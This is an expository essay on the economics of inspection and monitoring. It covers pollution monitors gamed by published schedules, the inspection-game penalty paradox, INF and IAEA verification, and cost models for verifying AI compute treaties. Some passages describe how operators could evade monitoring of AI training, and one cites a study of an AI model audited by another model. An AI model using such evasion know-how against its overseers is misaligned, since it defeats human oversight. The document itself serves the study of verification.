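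The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter rules, and the county can lose federal highway money if it exceeds them for long. Most monitoring sites collect the particles on filters, which staff fetch and take to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring every sixth day. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of monitors ran every sixth day, and the EPA published the dates before each year began.

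In the models' terms, this is a series of visits on known dates, each of which detects only what happens that day. An operator who could switch pollution on and off at no cost would comply on the monitored day and pollute on the other five.

Zou (2021) tested this in *Unwatched Pollution* with 13 years of data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much airborne particles weaken sunlight. Around 1,193 sites in 563 counties, particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, and did not differ among the five unmonitored days. The gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

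That average combines long periods with no gap and short ones with a large gap. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when they had been far below it. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite's measurements, a county with a recorded average of 15 would have a true average of about 15.9 if a 7% gap lasted all year, and 15.2 if the gap were 1.6%.

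Zou also used 490 cases in which a monitoring site closed. After the closures, pollution rose on the days the EPA's calendar would have scheduled for monitoring but hardly changed on other days. So the counties had been briefly cutting pollution on monitored days, not simply moving it to other days.

### Other explanations for the gap

Few natural causes follow a six-day cycle. The monitored day moves through the whole week, so weekends cannot produce the gap, and the weather does not depend on the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 sites that measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same dates but with no limit to enforce. At the sites that closed, a gap of 2.1% disappeared after they closed.

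The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The satellite measures the whole column of air above a 10-by-10-kilometre square once a day, and only through clear sky, while a filter collects particles at one point for 24 hours.

It is also unclear who cut the pollution. Factories usually don't see last month's readings, but local governments do, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Across 346 areas, Zou found that these warnings were about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. That increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it cannot be the main cause. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many wood product manufacturers. These plants run at roughly 60% of capacity and can move production by a day, while a coal power plant often runs around the clock. This is a correlation across counties, and Zou did not observe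 any factory changing its hours.

How hard it is to stop and restart therefore matters as much as the schedule. A computing treaty would have the wood mill's problem, since an operator can save a half-finished training run and resume it later. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been chance, which suggests that switching so often is too much trouble. But the EPA tends to monitor dirtier places more often, so the two groups of sites are not strictly comparable. Zou also did find a response at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor.

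The textbook remedy would be to monitor on secret random dates. Zou doubts the dates would stay secret, because filters need a lot of field work and local governments may be helping the polluters. More frequent or continuous monitoring looks more promising to him.

### Monitors that run every day

Continuous monitors can measure pollution every day, but only if someone keeps them running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air. They compared the dates of monitor shutdowns with the dates of air quality alerts, which local governments base on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the United States, they found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas that tended to be off around the dates of alerts. This pattern does not prove intent in any single case, since a heatwave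 might both worsen the air and stop a monitor. Mu and colleagues consider satellite data and estimates of the missing readings as possible remedies.

In China, private firms run the monitoring stations in cities other than their own. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a paper for a 2026 conference, examines what happens when a city also gives its assigned firm, or a related one, a contract for unrelated work. Measured air pollution drops noticeably around the time of signing. The unrelated work is unlikely to have cleaned the air, so it seems more likely that the firm is skewing the readings in the city's favor.

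The two studies suggest that the chance that a continuous monitor misses a violation depends heavily on who can switch it off. Neither study measures how much better a continuous monitor deters pollution than an occasional one.

### Extra visits to factories in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the pollution control board of the Indian state of Gujarat. The board inspected 480 plants as usual. It inspected another 480 about twice as often, assigning the extra visits at random. In the year before the experiment, the average plant had received 1.2 inspections, and about 40% of plants had received fewer than the rules prescribed. The officials who decided how to respond to an inspection report were not told which group the plant belonged to.

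The extra visits achieved little. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) includes a comparison in which about 60% of pollution readings at ordinary plants met the legal standard at the end of the experiment. With extra inspections, the share was about 2.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and average pollution hardly changed. Another test found weak evidence of better compliance at the legal limit but none at multiples of it. If that effect is real, the plants that responded were probably already close to the limit.

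Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. The board normally chose which plants to visit and focused on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, visits chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

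Yet Duflo and colleagues also found that the board knew rather little about which plants were polluting. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a visit makes a difference at only one plant in ten. Then 100 random visits would reach ten such plants, while a board that chose correctly only 30% of the time would reach 30.

The penalty may be another part of the explanation, since plants caught in Gujarat often faced almost none. In the supplement's figures, the board took no further action at about 83% of the steps in its dealings with plants. Even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit, it took none about 70% of the time. It issued only about one closure order a year for every 13 plants, and a random visit to a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to lead to one. Closure orders could work quickly. One plant that had done nothing after an inspection in September 2008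 was ordered to close the following January and installed equipment 16 days later.

Random inspection can use unequal odds. In the two-depot example, the inspector favoured the more valuable depot. The deadline models give every period the same odds because they assume that all periods are alike, but the plants in Gujarat differed from one another.

### The penalty paradox

When both sides choose simultaneously and the inspector is free not to inspect, game theory makes an odd prediction about the effect of heavier penalties, which seem the obvious way to make up for scarce inspections.

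Suppose a thief gains g from stealing and pays a penalty p if inspected. The inspector pays k for an inspection and earns a reward r if it uncovers a theft. If the inspector inspects with probability c, stealing is worth g − cp on average. If the thief steals with probability s, an inspection is worth sr − k. As in the Munich ticket example, both values have to be zero in equilibrium:

c = g/p and s = k/r.

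The penalty p does not appear in the formula for the level of stealing. If p rises, thieves steal less at first. Inspections then catch too little theft to justify their cost, so inspectors inspect less often, and stealing returns to its old level.

In Munich, doubling the fine halved both the checks and the fare dodging. Fare dodging fell too because the network keeps the fines, so a higher fine also raises r. The paradox appears only when the inspector's reward is separate from the offender's penalty. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same tension for an AI model trained alongside a second model that audits its answers.

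### Stealing in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from each other for 30 rounds, and the other half were inspectors. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief. The penalty was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 in the other 15, and half of the sessions began with the higher penalty. The computer formed new groups every round so that nobody could build a relationship with a particular opponent.

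| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of inspection | 83% | 20% | Fell, but by less than predicted |
| Predicted rate of theft | 50% | 50% | Fell |

Inspectors cut back when the penalty rose, a counterintuitive result that the theory predicts. But theft also fell, and by more than inspection did. In the statistical model, the estimated odds of stealing under the high penalty were about a third of those under the low one. Inspectors were too active when the penalty was high and too passive when it was low, and the thieves adjusted.

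*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that people learn slowly in such games. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who misjudge their opponents or make random errors, and concluded that penalties deter theft only because people are not fully rational. That conclusion may be too strong, because fifteen rounds give players little time to find an equilibrium in which each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. A longer game might have moved closer to the prediction.

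The formulas also predict that a larger reward for catching thieves would reduce theft and leave the rate of inspection unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspectors also inspected more. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents', although in equilibrium only their opponents' incentives would affect their behavior.

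*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it. In theory, fines reduce violations in this game and bonuses increase them, because an inspector who must pay bonuses to people who comply has less reason to inspect. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

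### Guessing the risk from the penalty

All these predictions assume that an offender can work out roughly how likely an inspection is. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) measured what people believe about this likelihood. The 675 participants played an online game once, in groups of three. One person could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. If caught, that person lost the points and paid a penalty of 100 to 1,900 points. An enforcer saw the penalty and chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The person deciding whether to take the points knew the penalty but not the detection probability.

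The rule from the one-shot game, with d = 1,500 and b equal to the penalty, gives the detection probability at which taking is no longer profitable. The last column shows the share of people who take, as implied by one of Friehe and colleagues' estimates. It covers people who expected a detection probability below 55% in the version where one player set the penalty and another chose the monitoring.

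| Penalty (points) | Detection probability needed to deter | Estimated share who took the money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 74% |
| 700 | 68% | 48% |
| 1,300 | 54% | 32% |
| 1,900 | 44% | 39% |

With a penalty of 100, taking the money was profitable even at the highest possible detection probability. About a quarter of these participants still left it alone, presumably because it belonged to a charity. The small rise in the last row is well within the margin of error.

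Enforcers tended to monitor more at higher penalties, the opposite of what the paradox predicts, when a person had chosen the penalty but not when a computer had drawn it at random. The experiment doesn't test the paradox directly, because the enforcers moved second and earned nothing for catching anyone. But it suggests that some people treat a severe penalty as a sign that the offence matters, rather than as a reason to monitor less.

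The potential takers did not anticipate this. About a third expected more monitoring at higher penalties, a third expected less, and the rest saw no connection or no clear pattern. On average, their estimates barely changed with the penalty. Only 34% guessed the actual detection probability, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five options. To deter anyone, inspectors may have to tell people how often they inspect.

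### From factories and students to states

A student who steals 5 points finds out within a minute whether it was a mistake and can try again. A government considering a secret violation decides once or twice, after long preparation, and can pay analysts to study the inspector, so it may come closer to the equilibrium than the students did. Penalties worked in Leipzig because the students made errors. Heavy penalties in a treaty would make up for loose inspection only if governments made similar errors.

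The paradox also arises only if the inspector can cut back inspections at will. Inspector leadership, or a frequency written into the treaty, removes that freedom. In the Leipzig game with a penalty of 25, a binding inspection rate slightly above 20% would make stealing unprofitable, however few thieves the inspectors caught. The budget is then the weak point, because governments that pay for years of inspections without a single violation may want to pay for fewer. None of these experiments included anyone in that position.

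Zou's counties resemble states more than the students do, since some of the players are governments that want to look good to a higher authority. But they could do so easily and legally by issuing a smog warning on a convenient day, which is much less risky than diverting plutonium. We therefore cannot use the 1.6% gap to estimate how often a state would cheat. The gap is better evidence that operators read a published calendar and use it when they are close to a limit.

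The result from Gujarat is the hardest to apply to inspections of states. The board could target dirty plants because they looked dirty, whether or not their owners wanted them to. A state that plans a violation will try to make the site look ordinary, and an inspector who visits only suspicious sites would then not go there. Some random visits to sites that raise no suspicion are therefore worth keeping, even if most of them find very little, as in Gujarat.

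## When continuous monitoring costs less than visits

Monitoring air quality daily in the United States cost about twice as much per site as monitoring it every sixth day, but it left no unmonitored days for counties to exploit. Arms inspectors must also choose between continuous monitoring and occasional visits, and some of the costs are public.

### Thirty inspectors at a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and rail cars. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

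A rail car takes minutes to pass a factory gate, so an inspector who came the next day would find nothing. The INF Treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans arrived at the Soviet plant in July 1988. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could patrol the perimeter and weigh, measure and scan any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. In 1990 they installed an X-ray machine called Cargoscan, which had cost about $40 million including its development. Eight times a year they could pick a missile at random and look inside its open canister. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, without an X-ray machine.

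The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put the cost of the Votkinsk site at $45–50 million to set up and $10–20 million a year to run. Most of the running cost was for people. Each three-week rotation of 30 inspectors cost $645,000 to $780,000, and there were about 15 rotations a year.

This estimate was too high. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, reports that congressional auditors later put the American cost of portal monitoring at $12.4 million a year for Votkinsk and Magna together. The auditors put the cost of a short-notice visit to a Soviet base at about $60,000, and of all such visits from 1991 to 2001 at $7.5 million. Ten years of visits cost less than one year of portal monitoring, and Krass doubted that the extra benefit was worth the money. Later treaties used portal monitoring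 less. It continued at Votkinsk under another treaty, START I, until December 2009. Republicans warned then that the inspectors' departure would cripple American verification (The Washington Times, 2009).

If Votkinsk accounted for half of the $12.4 million, the same money would have paid for about 103 visits a year, or one every three and a half days. Even at that rate, a banned missile could have left the plant between visits.

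Occasional visits are enough when the evidence lasts. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let inspectors watch the destruction of tanks from start to finish, but Krass reports that the parties found two visits sufficient, one to record the serial numbers and one to find the same numbers on the pieces.

### Cameras instead of residents

Stationing 30 people at each of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations the IAEA checked in 2024 would take over 39,000 people. The agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks that year, or a little over two per site. Between visits it relies on equipment, and by its own count it has used more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

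A continuously running camera that stores its pictures until the next visit makes that visit more thorough, but nobody learns of a violation any sooner. Transmitting the pictures between visits shortens the delay in detection. In a trial at the Mochovce nuclear power plant in Slovakia, cameras took a picture every five minutes and the system sent the data once a day, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates among its newly approved methods.

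Remote monitoring has saved only a modest amount of labour so far. The IAEA estimated that it saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010, while the agency's inspectors have spent more than 13,000 days in the field in some recent years. The 277 days do not include the value of finding a violation sooner.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It found that inspectors who worked for an international institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to check another.

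One likely reason is the number of sites. Cargoscan's $40 million comes to $3.1 million a year if a single plant uses it for 13 years. If 100 plants had shared the cost of developing a similar machine, each plant's share would have been trivial. Another reason is that the superpowers had satellites. All ten clauses in the data that protect satellites and other national monitoring systems from interference are in bilateral treaties, so the states in those treaties were also watching from a distance with their own equipment, not an inspectorate's. The ratio therefore shows who chose remote monitoring, but it is weak evidence that it was cheaper.

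### The cheapest visit schedule

To compare the costs directly, let a be the cost of a visit and λ the loss from each month that a violation goes undetected. The operator sees the visits, which never miss a violation, and a full check ends the reference period T. As at the spent fuel stores, k evenly spaced visits limit the delay to T/(k + 1). The inspector's cost, including the loss from the delay, is then

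ak + λT/(k + 1).

Each additional visit costs the same but shortens the delay by less than the one before. The cost is lowest when the price of one more visit equals what it saves, or a = λT/(k + 1)². This gives

k + 1 = √(λT/a),

and putting it back into the cost gives a minimum of

2√(λTa) − a.

(Since k has to be a whole number, the true minimum can be slightly higher. If λT/2 is less than a, even one visit costs more than it saves.)

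The inspector pays for visits every year, but a delay does harm only if there is a violation. So λ should be the harm done in a month multiplied by the probability that the operator cheats during the year. If a month of undetected violation would do $6 million of harm and the probability is 5%, λ is $300,000 a month. This estimate is the weakest part of the model, because nobody can measure either number and good monitoring would reduce the probability.

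Engineers have solved harder versions of the problem for equipment. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* covers tests that take time and can miss a failure. It allows any distribution of failure times but still assumes that failures happen by chance.

Sensors have a different cost structure. Let F be their yearly cost, including the follow-up of false alarms, and let δ be the time they take to reveal a violation. They are cheaper than visits when

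F + λδ < 2√(λTa) − a.

If λ quadruples, the best visit schedule costs roughly twice as much, because the inspector has to visit about twice as often and still loses more from delay. The cost of sensors hardly changes as long as δ is short, so the case for sensors is stronger when the stakes are high.

### One data center, with illustrative prices

Suppose a treaty limits what a data center may compute. The prices here are invented. A visit costs $100,000, λ is $300,000 a month, and the period is 12 months. Sensors cost $500,000 a year to install, maintain and read, and they reveal a violation within a day. They also raise two false alarms a year, each requiring a visit, so F is $700,000.

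For visits alone, λT/a is 36, so k + 1 is 6 and the inspector should visit five times. The visits cost $500,000 and the two-month delay costs $600,000, for a total of $1.1 million. With sensors, the equipment costs $700,000 and the one-day delay costs $10,000, for a total of $710,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best number of visits | Total with visits | Total with sensors |
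|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $1.10 million | $0.71 million |
| Loss of $100,000 a month | 2 or 3 | $0.60 million | $0.70 million |
| Visit costs $25,000 | 11 | $0.58 million | $0.56 million |
| Visit costs $400,000 | 2 | $2.00 million | $1.31 million |
| Eight false alarms a year | 5 | $1.10 million | $1.31 million |
| Sensors cost $1 million before follow-up | 5 | $1.10 million | $1.21 million |
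| Sensor data arrive after a month | 5 | $1.10 million | $1.00 million |

With the other prices unchanged, sensors become cheaper than visits once the loss exceeds about $135,000 a month. They stay cheaper with up to five false alarms a year, but with six, visits cost less. An inspectorate buying sensors should therefore ask about the false alarm rate as well as the price.

When the stakes are very high, even a one-day delay is expensive. Visits become cheaper than continuous monitoring again when the best schedule reaches about two visits a day, but at that frequency the inspectors might as well live on the site, as they did at Votkinsk.

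### When detection has a deadline

If detection is useful only within a critical time w, the inspector has to come about T/w times to be sure of meeting the deadline, at a cost of aT/w. Sensors that respond quickly enough cost F whatever the deadline is, so they are cheaper when

w < aT/F.

With the prices above, the break-even critical time is 100,000 × 12/700,000, or 1.7 months. Sensors would therefore cost less than visits for plutonium metal, which has a deadline of 7–10 days, and visits would cost less for spent fuel, which has a deadline of three months. At Votkinsk, the money spent on continuous monitoring would have bought a visit about every three and a half days, so that was the break-even critical time. The actual critical time was the time a train needed to leave the plant and disappear.

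As in the deadline game, deterrence may not require a visit in every critical period. If the penalty is three times the gain, independent random draws can deter the operator with a quarter of the visits. Sensors then cost less than visits only when the critical time is under 13 days, instead of under 52.

The sensors' delay, including the time someone needs to review the data and respond, also has to fit within the deadline. A daily transmission like the one at Mochovce is fast enough for a one-week deadline but not for a one-hour deadline.

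The IAEA's 2025 report similarly assigns more frequent and intensive checks to the routes by which a state could get a bomb fastest. It names better technology and better randomisation as the means to do this within the agency's budget, but does not recommend sensors over visits or the reverse.

### What a sensor cannot see

Now suppose the sensors are imperfect, and each daily reading misses a violation 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, this hardly matters, because a violation missed today will probably be detected tomorrow. The average delay is 1/0.8, or 1.25 days, and the chance of seven misses in a row is about one in 78,000.

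But a sensor's misses are rarely independent from day to day. A camera that faces the wrong door today will probably face it tomorrow. If a sensor can never detect 20% of violations and catches the others within a day, the average delay in a 12-month period without visits is about 2.4 months. That is nearly 60 times the delay for a sensor with the same first-day miss rate but independent daily misses.

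Write ρ for the probability that the sensor is blind to the violation. Visits can still find what it cannot see, so the expected delay is

(1 − ρ)δ + ρT/(k + 1).

The best number of visits now follows from k + 1 = √(ρλT/a). Blindness must therefore be fairly common before visits are worth their cost, but having a sensor does not make them useless. For the data center, a first planned visit pays for itself when ρ exceeds 5.6%.

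| Probability that the sensor is blind (ρ) | Planned visits | Expected delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 day | $0.71 million |
| 5% | 0 | 0.6 months | $0.89 million |
| 10% | 1 | 0.6 months | $0.99 million |
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 months | $1.15 million |
| 40% | 3 | 1.2 months | $1.37 million |

Visits alone cost $1.1 million, so sensors stop being worthwhile when ρ reaches about 16%. But if the inspector needs an average delay of less than a month to deter the operator, sensors are cheaper even with ρ at 20%. Sensors and two visits would cost $900,000 a year, while the 12 visits needed without sensors would cost $1.2 million.

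These totals count the two false-alarm visits only as an expense, but the visits are also useful if the inspectors look around. With two visits a year at random times, inspectors would find a violation in the sensor's blind spot after 5.2 months on average, compared with six months with one planned visit. This works only if the operator cannot set off the alarms itself.

A laboratory test is a poor source for ρ because the operator chooses the violation. An operator who knows the blind spot will use it, which raises ρ to 1 and brings the delay back to T/(k + 1). The estimate should rest on the probability that the operator has found a weakness the inspector does not know about. At Votkinsk, inspectors could look inside eight canisters a year, so someone who had learned how to fool the X-ray machine still risked being caught.

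A second sensor helps if it has different weaknesses. The IAEA has approved a dual system of containment and surveillance, which usually relies on seals and cameras, at a dry storage facility in Brazil. If each of two systems missed 10% of violations for unrelated reasons, both would miss only 1%. If both depend on the same power supply or the same technician, that figure could be close to 10%.

Continuous monitoring and visits always depend on the same host. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to camera recordings in February 2021 and later had cameras removed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that Tehran offered to hand over the recordings if the 2015 nuclear deal was restored. Unlike with a hidden blind spot, the agency knew at once that it could no longer see, and normally it could then send inspectors. But visits also need the host's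 cooperation, and the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. The formula assumes that visits continue when the sensor fails, which the equipment cannot guarantee.

### The cost to the host

Krass notes that hosting an inspection generally costs more than conducting one, because the host has to prepare the site and hide legitimate secrets. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend $1–2 million a year on INF visits to Soviet bases and up to $10 million a year on visits to its own.

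Resident inspectors can cost even more. The American government reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications around Magna from the Soviet inspectors who lived there. Over 13 years, that is $7.7 million a year, more than half of what the auditors found the United States was paying to run portal monitoring at both sites.

Treaty designers who count both sides' costs should add the host's share to a and F. Suppose each visit to the data center costs the host another $100,000 in lost work and protective measures. The best schedule is then three visits a year, and the total rises to $1.5 million. If each follow-up visit also costs the host $100,000, the sensors cost $910,000. They remain cheaper unless their constant presence costs the host more than $590,000 a year.

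The burden of continuous monitoring on the host depends on what the sensor reveals. A power meter outside the building reveals little, while a device that reads a chip's memory could expose a model that a company has spent billions on. The designers of Cargoscan tried to address this by building a machine that could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without showing how the SS-25's motor worked, but the Soviet Union was still uneasy about it. Some governments may refuse a sensor or a visitor whatever the terms, and then no value of λ will change the result.

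### What the proposals for AI choose

Counting chips in a data center is like checking the tanks. A removed chip is still missing at the next visit, unless the operator borrows a replacement for the day. A computation is like the train at Votkinsk, because it may leave nothing for inspectors to find once it is over.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, including inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. They note that inspecting a data center would probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. In that case both sensors and visits are needed, because the logs supply the evidence and inspectors check that the logs are genuine.

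Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, begin with visits because inspectors could immediately start counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none left the building. Chips that report their own location would make access unnecessary and might reveal only a rough position, but they would require new hardware and better protection against tampering. As a general rule, Scher and Thiergart say, more access can often make up for missing technology. In the cost model, this means paying for expensive visits while no adequate sensor can be bought at any F.

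One proposal is for inspectors to make violations easier to detect by limiting the data connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. To get around the limit, an operator would have to change the wiring. Cameras or a later visit might reveal the change, even if the training run itself left no trace.

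Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying first on a global sensor network that collects power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when the network found something odd or a state asked them to, and would make routine visits only to the most important sites. Some alarms would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally.

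This makes sense for large numbers of sites, but it leaves a gap at the smaller ones, because if visits depend on alarms, a violation the network misses will not bring an inspector. With ρ at 10% and a full check once a year, the expected delay is 1.2 months without routine visits and 0.6 months with one routine visit. A few random visits to smaller sites would help, and they matter more if cheats spread a forbidden training run over many modest data centers, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

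Wasil and colleagues would combine methods so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. But one evasion on their own list could defeat two methods at once. A data center built inside a power station might hide its electricity use from energy monitoring and its heat from infrared satellites.

Many of the sensors do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring are available now. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. An agreement signed today would therefore have to rely on visits and simple sensors for most of its first decade.

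False alarms may be the larger obstacle. Ansari cites software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Nor has anyone published a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 permitted jobs a year and 5% of them set off an alarm. If each of those 50 alarms required a $100,000 visit, follow-up would cost $5 million a year, making sensors far too expensive. If inspectors could settle most alarms by requesting records, at $2,000 each, the requests would cost about $100,000 a year.

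Ansari also argues that hardware used against a hostile state need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves visible evidence. Nuclear seals meet this standard. Under it, tampering would cause a visible failure instead of a hidden blind spot. But someone has to inspect the seal, so the cheaper standard again relies on visits.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000–3 million. If inspectors need the engineers' skills, visits will be expensive, which favours sensors. But AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, which favours visits, because inspectors can follow new instructions while a device may become obsolete. A $40 million device that had to be replaced after two years would cost $20 million a year, instead of Cargoscan's $3.1 million.

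## Material balances at a plutonium reprocessing plant

Cameras and seals suit things that stay in one piece, such as a cask of spent fuel or a missile in its canister. But a reprocessing plant cuts up spent fuel elements, dissolves them in acid and separates out the plutonium, which then moves from tank to tank as a liquid. Inspectors can't count the liquid as separate items, so they check the plant's accounting records.

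### The balance test

The plutonium in a plant at the start of a period, plus whatever arrives, minus whatever leaves, should equal the plutonium there at the end. Any difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,600 kg (including waste) and finds 390 kg at the end has 10 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). All four figures come from measurements, so the 10 kg may be entirely measurement error rather than missing plutonium.

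Avenhaus and Zamir set out the standard test in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1994). If the errors in the four figures are independent, their variances add up, and the square root of the sum is σ, the standard deviation of the balance. The MUF averages zero if the operator is honest and μ if the operator has removed an amount μ. The inspector raises an alarm when the MUF exceeds a threshold s.

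Write Φ(x) for the probability that a normally distributed error lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. An honest operator then faces a false alarm with probability 1 − Φ(s/σ). To hold this at α, the inspector sets s = zσ, where z is 1.645 for an α of 5% and 2.33 for 1%. After a diversion of μ, an alarm needs an error of only s − μ, so the detection probability is

1 − Φ((s − μ)/σ) = Φ(μ/σ − z).

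| Amount diverted | Detection probability, α = 5% | Detection probability, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 26% | 9% |
| 2σ | 64% | 37% |
| 3σ | 91% | 75% |
| 4σ | 99% | 95% |

For 95% detection with 5% false alarms, μ/σ − 1.645 has to equal 1.645, so the operator must have taken 3.29σ.

### Eight kilograms out of 7,500

Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium, 8 kg, within a month. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005), 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through Rokkasho in a year, while the error in measuring that flow is about 1%.

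Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the sum in 1990. With a 1% error and one balance a year, he found that a diversion would have to reach 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, before the test detected it with 95% probability. His result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg and a σ of about 75 kg. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gives a maximum output of 8,000 kg a year. (Both are design figures. The plant was originally due in 1997, and SRS Watch's *Japan’s Efforts to Stockpile yet more Weapon-Usable Plutonium Suffers Setback* (2023) reported yet another delay.)

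With a σ of 75 kg, the alarm threshold is 123 kg. If the operator takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to 6.2%. To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would have to measure about 31 times more accurately. Lyman notes that the IAEA's expected error for such plants was still 1% in 2001, as when Miller wrote.

Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security has since 2001. At a plant of this size, that would do little to help detect a theft of 8 kg. Even an inspector who raised an alarm in half of all honest years would detect the theft only 54% of the time. A lower detection probability might be enough for deterrence, however. If the penalty is four times the gain from the theft, and the operator's loss from a false alarm equals that gain, the rule from the one-shot game requires a detection probability of about 24%. The balance test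 reaches that with a false alarm rate of 21%, or about one honest year in five.

Missing plutonium is hard to detect mainly because large plants process so much of it. CNIC's *Data*, a review of Japan's plutonium by a Japanese citizens' group, reports that the older and smaller plant at Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004. With a 1% measurement error, the smallest loss inspectors could detect there with 95% probability was about 8.5 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity.

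The test also assumes that an honest balance averages zero, which is not true at real plants. Plutonium sticks to equipment, collects in scrap and leaves with waste that is hard to measure. In 2003 Japan admitted that Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received according to the reactors' figures. A few months later the government attributed 147 kg of this to waste, metal cladding and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely. CNIC adds that MUF can stay below 8 kg every year and still exceed 8 kg when added up over several years.

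For a time the IAEA replaced the 8 kg goal with a more modest one, 3.29 times the expected error. This goal disappeared from its criteria in 1991. Some observers saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thinks it may have concealed how poor the method was.

### Why more balances do not raise the detection probability

Inspectors can draw up a material balance several times a year, and an operator can spread a diversion over the resulting periods. *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1974) models this as a game in which the operator chooses how much to divert in each period and the inspector chooses how to reach one decision from the series of balances. More balances provide more data, so one would expect them to make detection more likely.

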